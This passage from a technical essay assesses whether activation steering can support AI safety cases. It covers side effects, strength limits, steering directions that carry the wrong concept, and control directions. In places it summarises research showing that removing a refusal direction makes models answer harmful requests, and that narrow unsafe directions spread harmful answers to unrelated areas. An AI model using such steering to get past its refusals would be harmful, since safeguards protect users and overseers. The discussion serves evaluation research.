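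Fan and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome from the first few tokens of a reply. They had the steered model write these tokens, ran the unsteered model on the same text, and gave a classifier a comparison of the two sets of activations. They scored its predictions of the three outcomes with macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, weights each outcome equally and has a maximum of 1. When the direction was an average difference, the classifier scored about 0.8 on concepts from training and about 0.72 on new ones. Outcomes were harder to predict when the direction came from a probe.

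The classifier caught 87% to 93% of over-steered outputs. Its most common error was labelling successes as under-steered, which it did for 20% to 37% of them. A developer who keeps steering on as a safeguard could use such a classifier to stop a reply that is about to become incoherent. But it would miss roughly one in ten over-steered replies, and it would not detect other changes in behaviour, because it only judges whether a reply is coherent and contains the concept.

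### Strength and lost capability

A strength that produces the intended behaviour may still cost the model some of its abilities. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set a limit on this cost in advance and looked for the strongest effect within it. The experiment applied CAA to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and to seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user. It protected three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science and common sense. For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer, using data about that behaviour alone, and then chose the strength α with the largest gain that satisfied

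LCB[ΔAₖ(α)] ≥ −ε for every protected test k

Here ΔAₖ is the change in accuracy on test k, LCB is the lower end of its confidence interval, and ε is the permitted loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If no strength qualified, the model stayed unsteered. Raj then froze each setting and tested it on new questions, without any chance to adjust it afterwards. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more of the behaviour or less) make 56 combinations:

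| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new data | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 38% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 73% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 77% |

A setting passed if it improved the behaviour and stayed within the permitted loss. At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed behaviour as intended, but only 9 kept the loss within one point. The average change in behaviour was about 12 percentage points on both the selection data and the new data, while matched control directions produced almost no change.

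Raj acknowledges that some settings may fail the one-point limit because of uncertainty rather than damage. Suppose steering changes 90 of 1,500 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change extends more than one point below zero, so the setting fails. A strict limit therefore needs a large test set. It also rightly puts the burden of proof in a safety case on the developer, who has to show that the loss is small, not just that no loss was detectable.

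Settings within the three-point limit still weakened abilities that the limit did not cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 10 percentage points on average, though with only 64 questions per condition, the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and this loss rose closely with the relative strength of the intervention, which Raj defines as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer.

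Relative strength is more informative in a safety case than α alone. Fan and colleagues found that, in two of their models, directions from probes needed an α about 20 times larger than directions from average differences did, so a reader who sees only "α = 2" cannot tell whether the intervention was slight or drastic.

Behaviour on multiple-choice questions also carried over unevenly to free text. Raj gave the models 24 open questions for each of three behaviours, and a language model rated the replies from 0 to 4:

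| Behaviour | Steered towards less | Unsteered | Steered towards more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy scores followed the intended order. Steering against hallucination slightly raised the hallucination score, at a setting that had seemed to work on two-choice questions. In 12 of the 288 comparisons, all from Llama 3.1, at least one reply failed to end even after a generous extension, and Raj excluded these comparisons before rating. Nobody checked the ratings against human judgement, so small differences in the table may not mean much. The failure to end is easier to interpret, and it would be a fault in itself for an assistant that writes to patients. A safety case should count such replies as failures rather than exclude them.

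### Side effects on other behaviour

Tests of mathematics and common sense would not reveal that steering had made a model pushier or less candid. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes across 67 behaviours, from concision to the detection of harmful intent, in three models with 4, 7 and 12 billion weights. The results form a table with a row for each behaviour steered and a column for each behaviour measured.

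For each entry, the researchers steered the model at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, from coding questions to complaints by angry customers, and generated four replies at each strength. Another language model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt, averaged the slopes and multiplied the average by the width of the usable range of strengths. If concision falls by 0.1 points for each unit of strength and the range is 5 units wide, the side effect is −0.5. The range excluded strengths at which the text broke down, so these side effects occurred in fluent replies.

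Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest tenth exceeded roughly 0.75 points in the two bigger models. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so general disturbance does not explain the pattern. These counts may be too low, because the design could not detect effects smaller than about 0.1 and the researchers treated every non-significant entry as zero.

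One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the table. Steering tended to make a model either more elaborate, with longer explanations and more initiative, or more terse. This could confound an experiment on the triage assistant. If adding the hazard direction makes the assistant more elaborate, it might mention more possible dangers and therefore escalate more messages, even if its assessment of the patient hasn't changed. The developer would need to measure elaboration along with escalation.

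The scores depend on the judge. A second language model agreed closely with the judge, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of fifteen prominent behaviours. So the evidence that steering has many side effects is stronger than the evidence for any single entry in the table.

### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues found that comparing steering directions does not work as a substitute for testing every behaviour. The comparison takes less computation than testing, for which they generated about 128,000 steered replies per model. It assumes that adding a direction will not affect refusal if that direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. However, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction was not positively correlated with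 the measured effect on refusal.

Any such measure has a basic flaw because similarity is symmetric, while steering towards A often affects B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

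The researchers built a better forecast from ordinary, unsteered replies. They trained a linear probe rⱼ to recognise each behaviour j at a later layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts activations at the later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Suppose the steering direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the probe's weights are (0, 1), so the probe uses only the second number. Their dot product is +0.8, which suggests that steering will strengthen the measured behaviour. If the layers between the steering point and the probe reverse the sign of the second number, the direction reaches the probe as (0.6, −0.8). The dot product is then −0.8, which suggests that steering will weaken the behaviour.

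Among the tenth of pairs with the strongest predicted effects, this method predicted the sign correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was weaker at ranking side effects. Its forecasts had average correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measurements, whereas two halves of the measured data agreed at 0.79 or better. These results cover only behaviours that the probes could recognise well. Knowing which behaviours are generally sensitive to steering worked better than this method for finding the largest side effects.

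Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, found similar promise and limits for SAE features. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan predicted whether adding the feature would have a consistent effect across contexts and how many other features it would disturb. In GPT-2, features selected for their predicted cleanliness had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. In Llama 3.1 they disturbed fewer features but were not more consistent, while in Pythia they were more consistent but did not clearly disturb fewer features. The most useful predictor also differed between models, so a developer could not assume that a forecast validated on one model would work on another.

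Forecasts this accurate can help a developer decide which behaviours to test first, but they cannot replace the tests, because between a fifth and a third of even the strongest predicted effects had the wrong sign.

### Side effects on safety

Some side effects concern the very properties that a safety case is supposed to protect. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three small models, using 17 datasets that cover bias, harmful content, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgement. They steered one property at a time and measured the rest. They call the unintended change "entanglement" and calculate it over the n datasets outside the steered area:

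Entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (score with steering − score without)²]

Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out, but a single figure can still hide a serious failure. A 30-point drop on one of ten datasets, with no change on the other nine, gives an entanglement of 9.5 points, the same as a 9.5-point change on all ten. A reader of the safety case would need the individual results to tell these apart.

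Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed the most. Their average entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 and was around 5% in the other two models, and the worst individual decline in social behaviour was 76%. Entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2%. The reasoning tests were multiple-choice, which may be why they did not show the kind of loss that Raj found in mathematics problems. A developer who uses only multiple-choice tests of ability could miss the areas where steering changes a model most.

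The results also depended on which behaviour was targeted. Siu and colleagues report the ratio of intended improvement to entanglement for each of the 15 combinations of method and model. The ratio exceeded 1 for 13 combinations when they steered against bias, but for only two when they steered against hallucination. In four combinations, steering against hallucination made the hallucinations worse. Steering against hallucination also shifted political opinions, to the left in Gemma 2 and to the right in Llama 3.1. A developer therefore cannot assume that side effects found in one model will be the same in another.

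In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé describe three kinds of specificity that a developer should test. They use "specificity" to mean that steering causes no unwanted changes, not that its effect belongs to the named concept. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviours closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it keeps those related behaviours when inputs differ from the ones used to build the direction, including inputs from people trying to defeat its safeguards.

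If the triage developer adds the hazard direction to catch more emergencies, general specificity requires the assistant's replies to remain readable. Control specificity requires the assistant to leave routine messages in the queue, and it fails this test because routine escalations rise from 20 to 120 out of 200. Robust specificity requires it to handle routine messages correctly even when they contain spelling mistakes or alarming words, such as a message from a patient who is "dying for a holiday" and needs travel vaccinations.

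Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity. The missing tests matter because steering a model for a seemingly harmless purpose can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when standard safety tests show little change.

Steering can also spread bad behaviour from one area to others. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) built directions from narrow sets of unsafe examples and found that the steered models gave harmful answers in unrelated areas. The effect appeared in several families of open models, but its severity varied greatly with model size and layer. A test confined to the area a direction came from can therefore miss most of the harm. Because the examples were themselves unsafe, the result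 does not show that every narrow direction spreads in this way.

Cao and colleagues also found that harmful answers became more common as steering strength increased, then less common at higher strengths, where the text degenerated. For this kind of harm, the worst case is at intermediate strengths, where the model is still coherent enough to give usable harmful answers, so a developer who tests only the highest strength would miss it.

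### What a safety case would have to report

For Assumption 1, the safety case needs the distribution of effects over inputs. In the triage example, if steering gained 12 escalated emergencies and lost 4, the full result is:

| 200 emergency messages | Escalated with steering | Not escalated with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated without steering | 176 | 4 |
| Not escalated without steering | 12 | 8 |

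A reviewer should read the four lost messages. They might share a feature, such as a calm tone, that would predict further failures, or they might be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same message. Running the unaltered assistant twice on the same messages would show how often outcomes change without steering. The same table would also suit a correction for clinical errors, where a lower total could hide new errors.

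The size of the worst effects matters as well as their number. Suppose steering moves 60 inputs by +2, leaves 39 unchanged and moves one by −30. The average is again +0.9, with one reversal instead of 30. But that one input might be a message from a patient having a heart attack, which steering moves to the bottom of the queue. A safety case should report the largest losses individually, or at least the average loss among the worst few per cent of inputs.

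A small test gives little evidence about rare failures. If none of 200 emergencies had been lost, the true loss rate could still be as high as 1.5% (with 95% confidence). To bring that bound down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 emergencies with no losses. Few practices could collect that many, so the developer might have to pool messages from several practices or make a weaker claim.

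The safety case also needs a dose curve, which plots the intended effect, the side effects and the share of broken replies against relative strength. The curve should cover strengths above and below the chosen one. If a slightly higher strength causes a sharp rise in broken replies, the chosen strength leaves little margin for inputs on which the model is more sensitive to steering. The developer should choose the strength on one set of messages and report the results on another, as Raj did.

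Assumption 2 can't cover everything, because nobody can test every behaviour. The developer can replace it with a narrower claim about a list of protected behaviours, each with a limit fixed before the test. In Goal Structuring Notation, this would turn an unsupported assumption into a goal with its own evidence:

- Goal G5: At the chosen strength, adding the hazard direction keeps every protected behaviour within its limit.
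- Context C2: The list of protected behaviours and limits, for example that at most 30 of 200 routine messages are escalated, that at most 1 in 1,000 replies is unreadable, and that the assistant refuses as many requests for other patients' records as before.
- Solution SN3: Results for each protected behaviour on messages not used to choose the strength.

The invented results would refute G5, since routine escalations reach four times their limit. The developer would have to lower the steering strength and test again on new messages, or stop using the direction as a safeguard.

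## What a steering direction can be said to mean

Even if the hazard direction in the triage example raised escalation on every emergency and left all other behaviour unchanged, it could still represent panic, which would make Assumption 3 false. The name "hazard" comes from the researchers rather than from any experiment. They choose a set of examples, compute a direction from them and name it after the difference they had in mind.

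### From an effect to a concept

Researchers usually justify naming a steering direction after a concept by appealing to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Park and colleagues formalised it in 2024 using counterfactual pairs such as "king" and "queen", which ideally differ only in gender. If the hypothesis holds for gender, changing only the gender in a text from masculine to feminine moves the activation in roughly the same direction whatever the text is about. A linear probe can then detect gender from the activation, and adding the direction to the activation makes feminine words more probable.

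Researchers often reason backwards from this, as with the politeness vector described earlier, and conclude that v represents behaviour B because adding v produces more of it. But adding a vector that doesn't represent B could also produce more of B, so the increase doesn't show that v represents it. The hypothesis supports at most the claim that some direction for B exists, not that v is that direction.

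In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the field draws unwarranted confidence from better-controlled work. Some of that work establishes linear structure for simple concepts, and some traces particular mechanisms in particular contexts. Studies of correctness or safety usually start from a concept the researchers have named in advance and derive a direction from examples labelled with it. The success of the controlled studies does not show that these directions represent what their names suggest.

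### What contrast pairs build in

Suppose a developer wants a direction for caution in medical advice. One contrast pair contains two answers to the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The cautious answer is "That depends on the tablets, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys. Please ask your pharmacist first." The incautious answer is "Sure, go ahead." These answers differ in caution, but also in length, tone and how close they come to refusing. Averaging keeps the differences that the pairs share, so the direction will include length if cautious answers are nearly always longer.

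In a toy model, the first number of the activation tracks caution and the second tracks length. Averaging the differences from two pairs, (1, 3) and (1, 5), gives v = (1, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.24 to the caution axis. Adding v mostly makes answers longer. Longer answers have more room for warnings, so a grader who counts warnings would report that the caution direction works. The developer can correct this by adding pairs in which the cautious answer is shorter. With two more differences of (1, −3) and (1, −5), the average becomes (1, 0).

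*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) shows the same fault in an image generator, where it is visible in the images. An "age" direction built from prompts such as "a young woman" and "an old man" changed people's gender along with their age. The remedy was to balance the pairs and use only the words relevant to the concept.

Multiple-choice pairs avoid many of these differences because the two texts differ only in the answer letter. However, the direction then comes from answer letters, while the developer applies it to whole replies. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a method for making models that process images and text acknowledge ambiguous questions, describes this as a format gap. The paper tested both kinds of pair because it was unclear whether a cleaner contrast or a closer match to real use would matter more.

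Some confounds are harder to balance. Suppose a developer steers a model to be nice, using a direction derived from answers that people have rated as nice. The raters can only judge how an answer looks to them, so the direction may represent looking nice rather than being nice. If a patient asks to hear that a lump is nothing to worry about, steering toward looking nice would favor reassuring her, even though the kind answer is to tell her to see a doctor. The developer can add pairs of answers like these, in which the kind one is unwelcome, but rated examples can separate the two properties only when the raters can tell which answer is kind.

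### Correct answers and expected answers

Yu and colleagues found a confound that affects directions for correctness, social bias and safety in question answering. They consider the total probability a model gives to each answer, summed over every way of producing it. A model that is usually right gives most correct answers a high probability, so in most pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one is also more probable.

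To separate the two, the researchers trained linear probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one to which the model assigned the higher probability. The probes still chose the correct answer on 70% to 83% of new questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the model. Someone who saw only this accuracy would probably conclude that the probes had learned to recognise correctness.

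In a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights, adding a vector built from correct-minus-wrong differences favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

The steering result covers one small model and two question sets. It concerns relative changes in probability, so it does not show how often the final answer would change. The mechanism could still explain some of the reversals on individual inputs described earlier. In the triage assistant, a "correct triage" direction that actually strengthens the assistant's initial answer would do the most harm in emergencies that the assistant already classifies as routine.

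### Where researchers read the activations

The content of a direction also depends on the activations used to compute it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* compared several sources for 20 steering targets, such as mentioning coffee, using many emojis or refusing, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. One source was the activation at the last token of a prompt containing an instruction ("Answer every question in an emoji-heavy style") and a question, before the model had written anything. Another was the average of the activations over a finished answer full of emojis. Directions from the end of the prompt had an average success rate of 48%, compared with 20% for directions from finished answers. Both figures use the best layers and strength found, so a developer with a single fixed setting should expect lower rates.

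The researchers conclude that effective directions mostly represent what the model is about to do rather than what the text already contains. They checked this on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, which are complete once the answer appears. Activations from just before the answer again produced much better directions than activations from text that included it.

Even an activation from just before the answer contains a lot of material unrelated to the target. In Gemma 2, activations for the full prompt and for the final question alone, without the instruction and examples that set the target, had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. When the researchers subtracted this shared part before averaging, success in Gemma rose to 86%, compared with 60% for ordinary contrast pairs.

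In the triage argument, the developer would probably read the activation at the end of the patient's message, just before the assistant writes its decision. A direction from that position may represent "about to escalate". If it does, adding it would raise escalation whatever the assistant's usual grounds for escalating are, so the experiment would not support goal G2, the claim that the assistant escalates emergencies because it represents clinical hazard.

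### Different vectors with the same effect

Better contrast pairs can reduce confounds, but Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that another problem would remain even with perfect pairs. A quantity is identifiable if only one value fits all possible observations. Venkatesh and Kurapath ask whether a steering direction is identifiable for a researcher who can read and change activations at one layer and see the resulting output.

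Two steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's output and still point in different directions. Suppose an activation has three numbers and only the first affects the output. Adding (1, 0, 0) raises the first number by 1, and so does adding (1, √3, 0), so the two vectors always produce the same output when used with the same prompt and steering strength. Yet the second vector is twice as long as the first, and their cosine similarity is 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart.

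Now let the first number represent panic and the second represent hazard, which the later layers do not use. Adding the vector (1, √3, 0) raises escalation only through panic. Cosine similarity would still suggest the label "hazard", because the vector's similarity is 0.87 to the hazard axis and 0.5 to the panic axis.

The general argument uses the Jacobian J, a table that lists how much each output logit changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. For weak steering, the output o is approximately

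o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Let v₀ be a vector with Jv₀ = 0, which means that adding it leaves the output unchanged. All such vectors together form the null space of J. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Any multiple of v₀ works equally well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. In the example, J is (1, 0, 0) and v₀ is (0, √3, 0).

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the model's layers are smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts vary enough for different degrees of a trait to produce different activations, and that steering has some effect on the output. The proof also needs the null space to contain more than zero, which these mild assumptions do not guarantee. A model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while its activations have only a few thousand numbers, so every direction could have at least a slight effect on some token.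 Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that far fewer directions have a noticeable effect. In that case, the remaining directions have weak effects rather than none, and the equivalent vectors produce similar outputs rather than identical ones.

J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. The authors expect different prompts to share most of their null space, in which case collecting more prompts would not help, but they did not measure the overlap. They estimated the size of the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, not from how activations affect the output. If each prompt contributed one activation, the variation could cover at most 199 directions in any model. The authors acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions in which activations do not vary are the same as those that do not affect the output.

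### The experiments on non-identifiability

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They built each steering direction from 50 contrast pairs. One formality pair contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request for a text to a friend about the quarter, so the medium and audience differ as well as the formality. Separate classifiers scored the outputs for each trait. The researchers measured differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

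| What they compared with steering by v | Difference in trait scores (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| v plus a random vector at right angles to it, ten tries | 0.12 on average for Llama, 0.13 for Qwen |
| The same with 50 random vectors | Averages from 0.08 to 0.29, depending on trait and model |
| A direction from another extraction method, principal component analysis | At most 0.25 |
| v plus a random vector, on familiar prompts, new topics and new genres | Mostly small, but about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts |

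The paper attributes the value of 0.7 to noisy classifiers for these two traits. That may be right, but the value is well above the paper's own threshold.

Low values in the table have more than one explanation. The random vectors in the first test had length one, so if v was much longer, adding them hardly changed it. The scores also compare one steered model with another, so two models would score alike if neither vector changed the trait much. This could be why the two sentiment directions in Llama produced similar scores despite lying more than 120 degrees apart.

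The paper's logit measurements suggest that the added vectors did not lie in a null space, where they would have no effect on the model's output. Steering Qwen with the truthfulness direction moved its next-token logits by a distance of 113, and adding a vector of equal length at right angles moved them by another 118. The paper compares the effect of adding such a vector with the larger effect of replacing v with a random vector, and reports ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. Geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, because replacing a vector with another of the same length at right angles moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one does. Qwen's five ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73, so they are no evidence of a null space. In Llama, however, the added vectors moved the logits less than steering had.

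The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the theorem, namely that quite different vectors can score alike on a coarse measure of a trait. That is still a problem for a safety case, because the evidence for a label usually consists of such scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that extra constraints, such as requiring a direction to be sparse or to stay the same across settings, might single out one vector, but they did not test this.

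### Two kinds of refusal

Refusal is the standard example of a behaviour steered by a single direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding one direction makes models refuse harmless requests and removing it makes them answer harmful ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this extends. It distinguishes refusal that comes from safety training, such as declining to write text that bullies a child, from refusal in general, such as declining a question about nuclear fusion because an instruction told the model to decline everything.

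Each pair for safety refusal consists of a harmful request and a harmless one. Each pair for general refusal consists of a refusal and a helpful reply to the same harmless request. The researchers used three statistical methods to extract sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 pairs of each kind, and tested them on small Llama and Qwen models. They define refusal as having dimension t if t directions are enough both to induce and to suppress it, and further directions add little. They counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent.

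A single direction was enough to steer safety refusal, and the results of adding it and removing it agreed. But the direction was not unique. All three extraction methods worked on Qwen and two worked on Llama, which supports the view that distinct vectors can have similar effects.

For general refusal, even five directions were not enough. In Llama, adding directions worked better up to about three and then levelled off, while removing them did not suppress refusal in any of the four test settings. In Qwen, removal changed refusal but also made many replies incoherent. A developer who had tested only addition in Llama would have reported a working refusal direction, although the model could still refuse without it. However, the researchers tuned the layer and strength for addition but removed directions from a fixed range of layers, so better-tuned removal might have more effect.

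The directions for safety refusal also did little to suppress general refusal. A safety case that cites "the refusal direction" should therefore specify the kind of refusal. Even "safety refusal" may be the wrong name, because the contrast pairs used to find these directions differ in the request, so the directions could represent harmfulness instead. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Braun similarly interprets disagreement among contrast pairs as a sign that different pairs bring out different representations of what people regard as one behaviour.

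### Labels for SAE features

The labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can also be wrong. Even an SAE for a small model can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) checked such labels by intervention in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They chose ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, and looked up features with matching labels. They strengthened these features in models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3 and counted how often the topic appeared when the models continued open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished".

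For comparison, the researchers turned the logit lens into a steering method. It has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to guess what a direction stands for. SAE features generally needed much larger changes to the activation than these directions did to produce the intended topic. The researchers attribute this mainly to inaccurate labels. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was sometimes a feature for beans, including coffee beans, so strengthening it produced text about coffee only some of the time.

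Linear probes also did worse than the logit lens, although they had classified every test sentence correctly. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned incidental properties of the training sentences. They also found that the SAE directions were nearly at right angles to the logit-lens directions for the same topic, even when both worked. They tentatively suggest that SAE features tend to reflect words the model has already read, while the logit lens concerns the next word. If so, a label can correctly describe what activates a feature but still be a poor guide to the feature's effect.

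These SAEs date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have better labels. But a label for a clinical feature would be harder to check than one for coffee. Suppose a feature labelled "chest pain" activates on those two words and little else. Clamping it to zero might stop the triage assistant from escalating messages that contain the words. This would seem to confirm the label, even though the feature would stay inactive when a patient writes that their chest has felt tight since lunch.

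### Claims that need the label to be true

The label on a steering direction is sometimes accurate. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested concept directions in models with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. Their test required a direction for Paris to make words about Paris more probable relative to words about Tokyo, and a direction for Tokyo to do the opposite. Steering had a specific effect at every model size, and in the Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights, between 71% and 100% of the concepts passed. Concrete concepts worked better than abstract ones. Cities are a favourable case because it is easy to check whether the output mentions the Eiffel Tower, and hazard has no equally clear marker.

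Venkatesh and Kurapath also limit their own conclusion. They accept that steering changes behaviour in the intended direction and describe the limitation as "representational, not functional". A safety claim that depends only on the function is therefore safe from their argument. One way to find out whether a claim does so is to replace the label with a neutral name such as "direction 17":

| Claim, with the label removed | Does it still support safety? |
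|---|---|
| With direction 17 removed, the bank's assistant treated matched applicants alike in 2,000 new pairs. | Yes |
| With direction 17 added, the triage assistant escalated 94% of emergencies instead of 90%. | Yes |
| The triage assistant escalates emergencies because direction 17 is active. | No, unless direction 17 represents hazard |
| Adding direction 17 did not change the bank's recommendations. | No, unless direction 17 represents "recent immigrant" |
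| Feature 17 stayed inactive in every session. | No, unless feature 17 represents harmful plans and activates whenever the model has one |

The claims that still hold after the change require only that the direction work as a control handle. Ordinary behavioural results support these claims, but only for inputs like those tested. Justification J1 in the triage argument was also meant to cover untested wordings, which requires the direction's label to be true. Steering would therefore add most to behavioural testing in the uses that depend on the label.

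A developer who wants to keep the label can at least give reviewers the information they need to challenge it. In Goal Structuring Notation, a context element attached to G2 could list the contrast pairs, the layer, the token position where the researchers read the activations, and the method that produced the direction. A nurse who reads the pairs may notice something the researchers missed, for example that every emergency mentions the patient's age.

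## Testing whether an effect belongs to the named concept

In the triage example, adding the hazard direction made the assistant escalate 100 more routine messages, but random directions of the same length might have made it escalate 75 more. Assumption 4 is that the effect exceeds that of well-matched control directions. A control direction is a vector that researchers add in the same way as the one they are testing, to measure how much of the effect would occur anyway. That measurement depends heavily on which controls they choose. The most detailed study of that choice is *SteerCheck*, an audit method that Luo, Liang and Xuan published in August 2026.

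### Why a random direction is a weak control

The usual control is a random vector with the same length as the steering vector. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all random vectors are almost perpendicular to any given vector. The cosine similarity between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 5,000 numbers per activation, the standard deviation is 0.014, and a random vector practically never reaches a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the steering vector.

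Suppose the hazard direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a panic direction. Comparing the hazard direction with a hundred random directions could show that it has a larger effect than directions unrelated to hazard or panic, but not that the effect comes from hazard, because the panic direction might also have a larger effect than the same hundred.

Random directions also tend to have weak effects, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that differences between two activations changed the model's predictions more than random vectors of the same length. An earlier researcher had found that the errors of sparse autoencoders disturbed the output far more than random errors of the same size, which suggested a serious fault in the autoencoders. With better controls, much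 of this apparent fault disappeared, though the result varied by layer.

A model can react much more strongly to some directions than to others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that sensitivity differed by a factor of up to about 70 across the directions tested. The paper's strictest control is built like a contrastive direction, by averaging the differences between 30 pairs of activations, but the pairs are chosen at random and have no concept in common.

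The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested directions meant to make a model carry out a particular task. In a Llama model, the target direction had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and none of four comparison directions of equal length exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the target direction scored 0.54, but three non-random comparison directions scored higher, between 0.61 and 0.67. A random direction scored 0.18, so a comparison with that control alone would normally have been taken to show that the effect was specific to the target direction.

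A single random direction is also a poor control because it may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the one random direction lowered the main outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, compared with no steering. The tested directions still moved the outcome by 18 to 34 points relative to this control, so the finding held. If the effect had been weaker, an unlucky choice of random direction could have hidden or exaggerated it.

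### Equal disturbance instead of equal length

*SteerCheck* matches directions by how much they disturb the model's output on unrelated text. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i without steering, and qᵢ is its probability with steering. If steering changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If a model chooses between two tokens and steering shifts their probabilities from 50:50 to 71:29, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.71) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.29), or about 0.10.

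The budget κ is the expected divergence on a set of neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour under test. For weak steering it is approximately

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where v is the direction, c is the steering strength and F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the activation. In words, the disturbance grows with the square of the strength, multiplied by the model's sensitivity to that particular direction.

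Suppose two directions of length one have vᵀFv equal to 5 and 0.05. At a strength of 0.2, the first gives κ = ½ × 0.04 × 5 = 0.1, while the second gives 0.001. Testing both at the same strength would compare a noticeable disturbance with almost none. For a fair comparison, the second direction needs a strength of 2, which also gives κ = 0.1.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, derive the same formula for vectors added just before the model's output stage. There, vᵀFv is the variance of the changes the vector causes in the logits, weighted by each token's probability. If a vector raises every logit equally, vᵀFv is zero regardless of the vector's length, because the probabilities stay the same. Entesari and colleagues warn that the formula holds only for small interventions. *FishBack* (2026) likewise measures changes in a model's predictions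 by KL divergence and extends the approach to steering at earlier layers.

The *SteerCheck* researchers did not rely on the approximation to set strengths. For each direction, they searched for the strength that brought the measured divergence on the neutral prompts to between 0.09 and 0.11. The search never used behaviour scores, so nobody could tune a direction to do well on the test. The formula does explain why a matched budget is useful. For a behaviour score s, the expected effect is

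Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (vᵀ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

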